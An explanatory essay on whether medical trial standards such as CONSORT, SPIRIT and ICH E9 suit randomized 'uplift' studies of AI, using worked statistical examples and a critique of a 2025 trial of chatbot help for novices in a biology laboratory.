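# Do Clinical Trial Standards Transfer to AI Safety Research?

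## What is a human uplift study, and why look to medicine for its rules?

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes human performance against a comparison group. Researchers typically give some participants a task and an AI model, give others the same task without the model, and compare the results. Most of these studies concern large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some examine benefits in software development, legal work, customer service or academic research. The rest examine dangers, such as whether a model would help someone without training take steps toward a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

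Nearly all of these studies are randomized controlled trials (RCTs), in which participants are randomly assigned to get the model or not. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running one in July and August 2025. Of the 16 separate studies covered, 15 were RCTs with at least two arms (groups of participants), six dealt with biology, and seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Ten of the experts had worked on only one such study, which suggests the practice is young.

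The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. AI companies have published policies that tie those decisions to evaluation results, policymakers increasingly look to uplift studies for evidence, and some laws now require evaluations of the most advanced models.

The name itself causes trouble. "Uplift" implies improvement, while the effect of AI access may be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer for this reason, and cite a study of software developers by Becker and colleagues as a case where AI access did not raise performance. They keep the word because people in AI policy have settled on it. They have settled on the label more than on the meaning, though. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed framework for these studies, compares the usage of four prominent organisations:

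- RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access.
- The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, means studies of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world.
- Anthropic's usage is close to the British one, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but comes without a methodological definition.
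- OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has applied it to changes in performance from one model version to the next, which involve no human participants.

A trial of whether chatbots speed up programmers is therefore an uplift study by RAND's definition but not by the British one, so pooling "uplift" findings across organisations may combine different quantities. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes the term "AI evaluation RCT" instead, for a randomized trial that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome. That term is more exact, but it excludes the occasional study without randomization. The older label works well enough if readers take "uplift" as a neutral name for a measured effect that can be negative.

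### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift

Researchers usually evaluate an AI model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that they give the model and score. Benchmarks are quick and easy to repeat on the next model, but they test the model alone, and a score by itself is a poor guide to what happens when people use the system. Red-teaming does involve people, who try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model, but usually without a comparison group. It can show that a model will produce a dangerous answer, but not how much more that answer helps someone than a search engine would.

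According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The model might help a novice less than its score suggests, because the novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, or may lack a manual skill that text cannot teach. It might also help more than its score suggests, because it can answer every follow-up question. The model o3 is now old, but the same uncertainty applies to any score that describes only the model.

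Trials are too slow to replace benchmarks. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that long, rigorous studies do not fit commercial release schedules. It proposes a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, to check whether benchmark results hold up when people do the work. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects on biology.

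### How a two-arm trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps untrained adults repair a broken radio. They recruit 200 people. A computer randomly assigns 100 to an AI arm, whose members may use the chatbot and the internet, and the other 100 to an internet-only arm, which serves as the control. Everyone gets the same tools, a radio with the same fault, and one afternoon to fix it. The outcome is whether the radio works at the end. If 46 people succeed in the AI arm and 34 in the internet-only arm, the estimated treatment effect is 12 percentage points.

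Without the control arm, the researchers would know only that 46% of people with a chatbot can repair the radio. A reader might credit the chatbot with every repair, even though about a third of the participants would have repaired the radio with a search engine.

Each participant *i* has two potential outcomes, Y*ᵢ*(1) with AI access and Y*ᵢ*(0) without it. The effect of access on that person is Y*ᵢ*(1) − Y*ᵢ*(0), which nobody can observe because each person attempts the task in only one arm. The treatment effect is the average of these differences across all participants, and a trial can estimate it. It is the effect of *access*, so someone in the AI arm who never opens the chatbot still counts toward that arm's results.

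Researchers must assign participants to arms at random because people who chose for themselves would not sort neutrally. Participants who are good with technology might choose the AI arm, for example, and they might also be better at repairing radios. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, whereas random assignment removes the systematic link between a participant's arm and all of their traits, recorded or not.

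Accounts of randomization often go one step too far here, and claim that it spreads those traits equally across the arms so that they cancel out. It does not, and a very small trial is enough to see why. Take four people. Ana can repair the radio with or without the chatbot, Ben can do it only with the chatbot, and Carl and Dora cannot do it either way. The chatbot changes the result for one person in four, so the true average effect is 25 points. There are six ways to put two of them in the AI arm:

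| In the AI arm | Success, AI arm | Success, control arm | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, Ben | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Ana, Carl | 50% | 0% | +50 points |
| Ana, Dora | 50% | 0% | +50 points |
| Ben, Carl | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Ben, Dora | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Carl, Dora | 0% | 50% | −50 points |

All six estimates are wrong, but their average is exactly 25. Randomization guarantees balance only on average over repeated assignments, so the one assignment the researchers get may be unbalanced.

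A larger sample reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If 40 of the 200 participants in the radio trial have soldered before, random assignment splits them evenly only about 14% of the time, and more than a third of the time one arm gets at least 23 of them. Researchers can prevent imbalance in traits they know about through stratification, which here means randomizing the people who have soldered separately from the rest. For other traits, they rely on the confidence interval, which accounts for chance imbalances. In the radio trial, the 95% interval for the effect runs from roughly −1 to +25 points, so even a 12-point difference among 200 people, a larger sample than many uplift studies have, is compatible with no effect.

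The guarantee also applies only to the original randomized groups. If the researchers drop ten people who gave up on the chatbot in frustration, those who remain in the AI arm are a selected group, and the guarantee no longer holds. Our World in Data's *Why randomized controlled trials matter and the procedures that strengthen them* treats randomization as one of several protections, alongside control groups, concealment and preregistration (recording hypotheses, outcomes and analyses in a dated registry before seeing the data). Medicine has written rules for all of these protections, which guard against carelessness and against the incentives scientists and funders have to exaggerate.

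### Reporting standards and design standards

Those rules include reporting standards and design standards. A reporting standard lists what a paper or protocol must disclose. Medicine's main ones are CONSORT, for the results of randomized trials, and SPIRIT, for trial protocols. A design standard explains how to plan, conduct and analyse a study. The leading example is ICH E9, an international guideline on the statistics of clinical trials.

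A badly designed trial can still meet a reporting standard. If the radio trial had ten people in each arm and the researchers switched the outcome halfway through from "the radio works" to "the participant located the fault", their paper could satisfy the standard in full, provided it disclosed the sample size, the switch and the reason for it. A design standard would have required them to fix the outcome beforehand and recruit enough people to detect an effect of the size they cared about. A paper can also describe a careful trial in so little detail that readers can't tell it from a careless one.

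Paskov and colleagues found that published results of uplift studies often leave out key details of method because of safety concerns, and that three of the 16 studies they discussed would probably never be made public, for proprietary or security reasons.

Reporting rules should transfer more easily than design rules. Reporting how many participants dropped out makes sense whether the treatment was a pill or a chatbot, whereas advice on how to run a trial depends on the treatment. But a medical checklist reflects what tends to go wrong in medicine, so a paper could complete one and still leave out something readers need to interpret an uplift result. *Principles and Guidelines* faults the existing frameworks for giving too little guidance on how to document the instructions participants received, or what they did with the model's output. It also argues that CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, the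 extensions of the two checklists for trials of medical AI, assume a fixed treatment, clinical outcomes and well-established regulatory oversight.

### The case for borrowing

Advocates of borrowing medicine's trial rules argue that both fields run trials on safety-critical technology to give policymakers evidence they can act on. Medicine's rules came out of decades of consensus-building and are used almost everywhere clinical trials take place, while AI safety has no consensus rules for RCTs. Advocates therefore think it would be wasteful to start from nothing. Until the field has its own standards, they say, uplift researchers should include every CONSORT item in their papers, use SPIRIT for their protocols, and consult ICH E9 on statistics.

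Shen Zhou Hong, a data scientist who designs uplift studies at the research organisation Active Site, says he already holds them to the same standards as clinical trials, naming SPIRIT, CONSORT and ICH. He previously worked on a large osteoarthritis trial at Johns Hopkins.

The advocates themselves caution that randomized uplift studies are so new that definitive recommendations are hard to make, and that clinical standards may not always apply to AI safety. They offer the medical documents as a starting point.

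They are clearly right that there are no agreed rules. *Principles and Guidelines* describes the evaluation of advanced AI as having virtually no established standards of best practice, and notes that STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk from AI models, explicitly excludes trials of this kind. The Evals-consensus project aims to build agreement on evaluation practice through the Delphi method, a structured way of consulting experts. It was new in February 2026 and still inviting people to join, according to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

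That is a reason to have rules, but not specifically medicine's rules. Economists, psychologists and software engineers also run randomized experiments on people and have their own conventions. *Principles and Guidelines* draws its 33 guidelines from all of these fields as well as from the health sciences. Some experiments in these other fields may resemble uplift studies more closely than medical trials do. For example, a trial of whether a chatbot makes people better at a task looks more like a test of a teaching method than a test of a pill.

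Wide adoption of the medical rules also doesn't show how well they work. The same framework cites systematic reviews that found small samples, missing randomization and inadequate transparency in medical research.

The two fields also differ in what sponsors hope to find, which matters most for studies of misuse. The sponsor of a new drug usually hopes the trial will show an effect, and many of medicine's safeguards exist to stop sponsors from finding one that isn't there. A company that tests whether its model helps people build weapons hopes to find no effect, so a trial too small or sloppy to detect a real one would suit it, while such a trial would hurt a drug company.

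## What do clinical trial standards require, and do they work?

The CONSORT checklist dates from 1996. Its latest revision, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), lists 30 items that every report should contain, along with a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. It adds seven items to the 2010 version, revises three, deletes one, and groups several under a new heading, open science. Most of the items address a known way in which a trial can mislead its readers.

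### What authors must disclose under CONSORT

Authors must identify the study as randomized in the title and summarize its design, methods and results in a structured abstract. Many readers read only the abstract, so leaving out a disappointing main result can mislead them even if the full paper reports it accurately.

The open science items cover the trial's registration, its protocol and analysis plan, its data and code, and its funding and conflicts of interest. The registration date matters because a public record that predates the results lets readers catch outcome switching, which means measuring several outcomes and then presenting whichever came out well as the main result. If researchers test a useless treatment on 20 independent outcomes, each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks like a success. A registry entry also makes it harder for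 a sponsor to hide a trial with unwelcome results, since anyone can see that the trial took place.

Outcome switching is common even in leading medical journals. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial published in five such journals over six weeks in late 2015 against its earlier protocol or registry entry. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which lets researchers change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the changes. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. About a quarter of the planned primary outcomes were not correctly reported as primary outcomes. Researchers declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they added, leaving 365 undeclared.

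The methods items require researchers to describe who could take part, what each arm received, how they chose the sample size, and exactly how and when they measured each outcome. If an outcome is vague, researchers can switch between measures. In the radio-repair trial from the previous section, "repair performance" could mean working radios, minutes taken or faults located. Researchers must also explain any interim analyses and rules for stopping early. If they check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first "significant" difference, their chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

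The randomization items cover how researchers generated the random sequence, how they concealed it, and whether the staff who enrolled participants could see it. Suppose a recruiter for the radio trial hopes the chatbot will do well and can see that the next place is in the AI arm. The recruiter might enrol a candidate who looks handy and ask a clumsy one to come back tomorrow. The arms would then no longer be comparable, even though the sequence was random. Allocation concealment prevents this by keeping each assignment hidden until the participant has enrolled.

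Blinding starts after assignment and keeps participants, staff, outcome assessors or analysts from knowing who is in which arm, so that their expectations can't affect the result. Authors must say which of these people they blinded and how. The term "double-blind" is not enough on its own, because readers can't tell which two groups it refers to.

In the results, authors report the effect on each outcome with its precision, and for yes-or-no outcomes they give both absolute and relative effects. A rise from 1% to 2%, for example, is an absolute increase of one percentage point but a relative increase of 100%, which sounds more dramatic. They must separate planned subgroup analyses from those added afterwards, since searching through enough subgroups will usually turn up an apparent effect by chance. A new item covers how the treatment was delivered and how well participants adhered to it.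 Without that information, readers may conclude that a treatment doesn't work when hardly anyone used it.

The 2025 revision gives more space to harms. Authors must explain how they defined and assessed harms, and report all harms or unintended events in each arm, which makes it harder to dismiss side effects with a phrase like "well tolerated". The final item, on limitations, covers bias, imprecision and how far the findings generalise, and is meant to discourage authors from claiming more than their data support. Generalisability used to be a separate item, the one Hopewell and colleagues deleted.

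### The participant flow diagram

Dropouts are easy to hide, and the flow diagram makes authors account for them. The template from CONSORT (2026) begins with the people whom researchers assessed for eligibility, those they excluded, with reasons, and those they randomized. It then follows each arm separately. Suppose the researchers in the radio trial assessed 260 people and excluded 60 of them: 35 did not meet the entry criteria, 20 declined and five had other reasons. The other 200 might have fared like this:

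| Stage | AI arm | Internet-only arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allocated | 100 | 100 |
| Did not receive the treatment | 5 (never opened the chatbot) | 0 |
| Stopped early | 20 (gave up in frustration) | 4 (gave up in frustration) |
| Excluded from analysis | 20 (those who gave up) | 4 (those who gave up) |
| Analysed | 80 | 96 |

As before, 46 people in the AI arm and 34 in the internet-only arm ended up with a working radio. If the analysis excludes people who dropped out, the success rates are 57.5% and 35.4%, a difference of 22 points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 37. If it includes all 200 people and counts the dropouts as failures, the difference is 12 points, with an interval from about −1 to 25. Excluding the 24 dropouts makes an inconclusive result look clear. CONSORT does not forbid this, but a reader who sees 20 dropouts in the AI arm and four in the internet-only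 arm knows to ask about it.

Many trial papers still don't report full participant numbers. *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion*, a review of trials in newborn babies, found that only 76.6% of papers had a flow diagram and 55.0% gave the full numbers from screening to analysis, with reasons for leaving eligible babies out.

### SPIRIT 2025

SPIRIT, first published in 2013, covers the trial protocol, which researchers write before they enrol anyone. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items. It adds two items (patient and public involvement, and trial monitoring), revises five, and deletes or merges another five. It also has an open science section.

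Many of the items match CONSORT's but cover what researchers plan to do instead of what they did. Others concern decisions that a finished paper may never mention, such as why the researchers chose their comparison treatment, how much authority the sponsor has over the analysis and reporting, and who can stop the trial. Researchers must also plan how to keep participants from dropping out, and list any outcome data they will collect from those who stop the treatment. In the radio trial, that would have meant deciding in advance to test the radios of people who gave up.

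The main abuse a protocol is meant to prevent is researchers changing their plan to fit the data. They may amend the protocol during the trial, but every version should include a dated record of the changes so that readers can compare the original plan with the published paper. Readers can do this only if the protocol is public. Goldacre and colleagues could find a pre-trial protocol for only 29 of the 67 trials they examined and had to rely on registry entries for the rest.

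### What ICH E9 adds

Unlike the two checklists, ICH E9 advises researchers on which analysis to choose. After the three participating regulators endorsed it, the US drug regulator, the FDA (1998), published it as guidance for trials that support applications to market a drug. A 2019 addendum, E9(R1), explains how to state exactly which effect a trial estimates.

The statistical analysis plan details how the researchers will analyse their data. Under ICH E9, they may update it after a "blind review", in which they look at the data without knowing who was in which arm. They must finalise it before breaking the blind, and formally record both dates. Analysts make dozens of small decisions, such as what to do with an extreme value, and if they know which choice favours the treatment, they may make that choice unintentionally. Only analyses planned in the protocol count as confirmatory.

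ICH E9 also defines the groups of participants that researchers may analyse. The full analysis set comes as close as possible to intention-to-treat, which means comparing all participants by the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. The per-protocol set includes only those who followed the protocol well enough, for example by completing a minimum amount of treatment. Researchers must define the exclusions before they learn who received which treatment.

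The two sets can give different results. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in the AI arm never open the chatbot and succeed at the same rate as the control arm, 34%. If 54% of the other 60 succeed, the success rate for the whole arm is 46%. The full analysis set then gives an effect of 12 points, while a per-protocol analysis, which leaves out the 40 non-users, gives 20. The 20 points is what users gained from the chatbot if users and non-users were otherwise alike, but they may not be. More capable participants may have been more likely to open the chatbot, for example. According to the FDA text, this bias may be severe.

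For a trial that aims to show that a new drug is better, ICH E9 makes the full analysis set the primary one. Including participants who ignore the treatment usually shrinks the estimated effect, which guards against overoptimistic claims by the drug company. When the aim is to show that two treatments are comparable, including those participants makes the treatments look more alike, and ICH E9 warns that the full analysis set is then generally not conservative. Much the same problem arises when an AI company hopes to find no dangerous uplift. Uplift researchers who adopt intention-to-treat as their default should therefore also follow the advice to plan both full-set and per-protocol analyses and discuss any difference between them.

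ICH E9 sometimes allows researchers to exclude participants who took no medication, but only if knowing their assigned treatment could not have influenced whether they started. Participants in an AI arm know they have been offered a chatbot, so researchers can't use this exception to exclude those who never opened it.

ICH E9 recommends no universal method for handling missing data. It advises researchers to try to prevent gaps, choose a sensible way of handling them in advance, and check whether other methods would change the result. Suppose ten of the apparent failures in the AI arm were really people who took their radios home before anyone could test them. The estimated effect could then be anywhere from 12 points, if none of those radios worked, to 22 points, if all of them did.

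### Do checklists improve reporting?

The evidence for CONSORT is weaker than its reputation suggests. The best-known review, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), summarises a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. It drew on 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, and mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' 1% threshold. The largest was for allocation concealment, which trial reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

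None of those evaluations was a randomized experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors, and either could explain the gap. Three of the five reviewers disclosed that they had led the development of CONSORT. Hopewell and colleagues cite the figure of 25 out of 27 and acknowledge that it can't prove causation, but they don't mention that most of the differences were not significant. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes a broader systematic review, covering nine reporting guidelines, that was inconclusive about whether endorsement is linked to more complete reporting.

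Reporting has improved over time. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check 21,041 open-access trial papers against CONSORT. Papers from 1966–1990 reported 27% of the items on average, and papers from 2010–2024 reported 57%. In a sample of 70 papers, human reviewers judged 81% of the model's assessments fully correct. Across the whole period, only 16.1% of papers described how the researchers concealed allocation, and 2.2% stated where to find the protocol. The model checked only the main paper, so it missed anything reported elsewhere. The study can't isolate CONSORT's contribution, since trial registration and journal policies changed over the same decades.

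Experiments on journals are a better guide to cause and effect. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two trials that randomized manuscripts. For half of them, peer reviewers received an email listing ten important and often neglected items to check. Among 243 published trial reports, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten CONSORT items with the reminder and 66.6% without it, a difference of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). Among 178 published protocols, the figures for SPIRIT items were 46.1% and 45.6%. The reminders may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

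A more demanding intervention worked better. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomized 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. For half of them, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight core items and sent the authors specific requests for whatever was missing. After revision, the checked papers adequately reported an average of 1.43 more items than the others (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). This was a small trial at one journal, and the team imputed scores for six papers that editors rejected.

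Authors had submitted a completed CONSORT checklist with all 24 papers, yet before peer review the papers adequately reported fewer than five of the eight items on average, so filling in the form evidently had not made them complete. The expert check took an average of 87 minutes per paper, which might burden a journal with thousands of submissions. AI safety has so few uplift studies that the time required would be trivial, and on this evidence the check would be a better use of effort than requiring the form alone.

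### Does complete reporting lead to better trials?

Chan and colleagues concede that a badly designed trial can satisfy every SPIRIT item. The usual defence of reporting standards is that disclosure at least lets readers detect a bad trial.

Readers often can't judge a trial when the report is incomplete. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* looked at 989 trials that Cochrane reviewers had assessed for risk of bias. The reviewers had marked 39% of their 6,471 judgements "unclear", including 61% of the judgements on allocation concealment. But a paper can appear complete and still mislead. Goldacre and colleagues needed an outside record and between one and seven hours per trial to find the switched outcomes. If an AI company keeps its protocol secret and never registers the study, nobody outside the company can check its uplift results this way, however thorough the paper looks.

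Defenders of checklists also argue that having to report a step changes what researchers do. A team that knows it will have to describe its allocation concealment may set up a proper system, if only to avoid reporting that it had none. This is plausible for cheap steps, but less so for expensive ones such as recruiting 500 more people. CONSORT can't improve how a trial is run if the researchers first open the checklist when they write up the results. SPIRIT has a better chance of changing conduct because researchers use it at the planning stage.

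The largest study of the question seems at first to support this argument. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* (Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues, 2021) estimated the risk of bias in papers published between 1966 and 2018 with a machine-learning tool. The estimated risk from poor allocation concealment fell from 63% in the early 1990s to 51% in 2010–2018. The risk from poor random sequences also fell, but the risk from unblinded participants and staff rose after 2000.

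The tool puts "high" and "unclear" risk in the same category. If a 1992 trial and a 2015 trial both concealed allocation properly, but only the 2015 paper included this detail, the tool would tend to rate the later trial as lower risk. Better reporting could therefore account for some or all of the apparent improvement in conduct.

*Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias* covers 4,715 acupuncture trials over five decades and separates high risk of bias from unclear risk. The share of trials at high risk, meaning their methods were inadequate, did not fall significantly on any of the six measures. This counts against the idea that reporting rules improve conduct, but it comes from a single field. Fuller reporting could also hide a real improvement in other trials, because it lets reviewers rate some trials as high risk that they would once have called "unclear".

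Chan and colleagues cite reviews that found more complete protocols after 2013, but say only that following SPIRIT "may promote" better design and conduct. A convincing test would randomly assign research teams to plan their trials with or without SPIRIT, then compare how they ran them. Until someone does that, AI safety researchers have little reason to expect the checklists alone to make their trials sound, though helping readers is still a good reason to adopt them.

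## What happened when an AI safety trial followed the clinical rules?

One team has adopted nearly all of medicine's standards in an AI safety trial, though nobody has tested experimentally whether those standards improve such trials. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial that Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They state that it meets CONSORT 2025 and call it the largest and longest randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with complex work in a physical biology laboratory.

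### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial modelled the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. To keep it safe, the researchers used low-risk materials and split the work into tasks that did not feed into one another. Participants began with a warm-up task, measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The final task was measuring a quantity of RNA. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks.

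The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out which materials to request, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The 77 people in the AI arm could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. The 76 people in the internet-only arm could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network. Nobody in either arm could post questions online or message people for help. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using chatbots before randomization.

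### What the researchers took from medicine

An independent ethics board approved the protocol and every amendment, and a biosafety committee also approved the work. The researchers registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website for registering studies, before participants began any activities. They registered the full statistical analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding. Following the ICH E9 addendum, the plan defines the exact effect to be estimated as the difference between the arms in the share of participants who completed the core tasks, whether or not they dropped out or broke the rules.

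An independent statistician assigned participants to arms with a program that used public random numbers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The researchers had registered in advance which times they would take the numbers from, so nobody could rerun the assignment until it gave a convenient split, and outsiders can audit the procedure. The statistician loaded the assignments straight into a database that hid them from staff. The program randomized all participants in a single batch after everyone had enrolled, so recruiters could not steer promising candidates into one arm.

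Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, so the trial blinded the people who judged their work. Each participant had a secret code for submitting samples and a separate nickname for daily use. Two coordinators with no role in assessment or analysis collected the samples, and the assessors received them in batches that mixed the two arms. Hong and colleagues count all other staff as blind to the assignments, but it is unclear how that worked in practice. The arms occupied separate spaces, and according to Active Site's summary, safety officers supervised participants continuously. An officer who saw a few screens could have guessed which arm they were watching. This probably mattered little, because the outcomes came mostly from instruments rather than human judgment.

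The full analysis set included all 153 people. The per-protocol set included the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions or finished every task early. An independent committee of three decided who qualified, without knowing which arm each person was in. It excluded 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the internet-only arm, so the losses were nearly even, unlike the lopsided dropout in the radio example.

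Inclusion in this per-protocol set depends more on attendance than on AI use. Participants counted as having engaged with the treatment if they had just one recorded interaction, such as a query or a training event. Use in the AI arm ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The per-protocol analysis therefore estimates the effect of AI access on people who kept attending, which may differ from the effect on people who relied on the AI.

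The claim to satisfy CONSORT 2025 is slightly overstated. The title does not identify the study as randomized, which is the first item on the checklist, and the abstract is a single unstructured paragraph. Those lapses are trivial, but the gap on harms is more serious. Hong and colleagues describe their safety precautions but do not report whether any accidents or injuries occurred, or how many there were in each arm. Their text also omits how many people applied and whom they turned away. The team was careful and knew the checklist well but still left things out, much as happened in the *BMJ Open* experiment. An expert check like the one in that experiment would probably have caught these gaps in an hour or two.

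### Little difference at the finish, more along the way

Nine people completed all three core tasks, four in the AI arm and five in the internet-only arm. These are the results for the full analysis set:

| Outcome | AI arm | Internet-only arm | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | P value (one-sided) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
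| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

The P value of 0.759 means that if AI access made no difference, at least four of the nine successes would fall in the AI arm about 76% of the time. The test is one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit from AI, not a harm. Moving one success from the internet-only arm to the AI arm would have put the AI arm ahead, but a significant result would have required at least eight of the nine successes to be in the AI arm.

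The primary result rules out a large absolute increase in success from AI access, but not a large relative one. The researchers had planned for AI to add about 22 percentage points to the success rate, and the confidence interval excludes anything above seven. But seven points would have doubled the success rate of the internet-only group. AI access may therefore have doubled a novice's chance of finishing, left it unchanged or reduced it. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered because success was much rarer than they had assumed. It was also rarer than the specialists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* had forecast.

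Cell culture was the AI arm's best task, but the result was significant only in the per-protocol set, where 79.7% of the AI arm succeeded against 62.5% of the internet-only arm (P = 0.025). The exclusions that produced this set removed 11 failures and two successes from the AI arm, and ten failures and two successes from the internet-only arm. Those numbers are nearly even, but people who were failing may have stopped coming for different reasons in each arm, so randomization no longer protects the comparison. Hong and colleagues made the full set primary and published both results, so readers can see that significance depends on whether these 25 people are excluded.

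Two further choices make the cell culture finding less secure than the per-protocol figure suggests. The preferred threshold for one-sided tests in ICH E9 is 2.5%, but the researchers used 5%. They also did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, reasoning that each reflected a distinct skill. If the four outcomes were independent and AI affected none of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result would still be 19%. However, the AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), and those who succeeded needed fewer attempts. AI probably does help with this task, but the evidence is weaker than Hong and colleagues imply when they write that AI access "did improve" performance.

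Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an unplanned analysis, fitting a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model treats AI's effects on the tasks as related but not identical, so each task's results inform the estimates for the others, and it allows some participants to be more able than others. The researchers estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14% would succeed with AI, with a credible interval of 7% to 26%.

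This analysis uses the data better than comparing four successes with five, but the researchers devised it after the fact, and it extrapolates a long way from five tasks to a "typical" one. They compared four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted results it had not been fitted to. The others gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the choice made little difference to the result. Hong and colleagues describe the likely uplift as modest, which fits the central estimate much better than the upper end of the interval.

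The AI arm also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17, with no explanation for the different count.) These steps overlap, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four, so an early lead tends to carry forward. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance. The researchers had also registered one intermediate milestone for each of these four tasks. The AI arm did better on three and slightly worse on the fourth, but none of the differences were significant.

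One of the 22 steps was scored too generously. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right components from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right ones, but many had also requested wrong ones. Based on what participants used in their last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked.

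Twelve people in the AI arm completed the task. The original coding implied a success rate of 21% (12 in 56) at the hands-on stage, but the rate could be as high as 41% (12 in 29). Many failures began with a wrong choice on a screen rather than poor manual technique. The primary outcome is unaffected. These counts cover only the AI arm, so they do not show which arm would do better at the hands-on stage if both were recoded.

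Readers of the original paper were unlikely to notice this, because the paper lists requesting the correct materials as a step but doesn't say that a request with extra, wrong materials would also pass. Finding the problem meant reading the notebooks and chat logs, which no reporting checklist would have required the paper to include.

### Where the rules strained

The treatment changed during the trial. By METR's count, four new frontier models came out while it was running. The AI arm received GPT-5 at session 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 at session 35. Hong and colleagues disclose both dates and each company's share of total use, but they do not compare results before and after the additions, so readers cannot work out what the newer models contributed.

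The researchers also changed what counted as success. On the second day they added an easier standard for the warm-up, because few participants were passing it and nobody could move on until they did. They lowered one requirement in the DNA task before anyone had submitted a sample, because they realised the supplied kit could not meet it. The most consequential change came after the trial ended, when they cut the amount of virus participants had to produce to a fifth of the original target. They explain that they had given participants too little material to reach the original target, and that they set the new one to match what their own staff could achieve.

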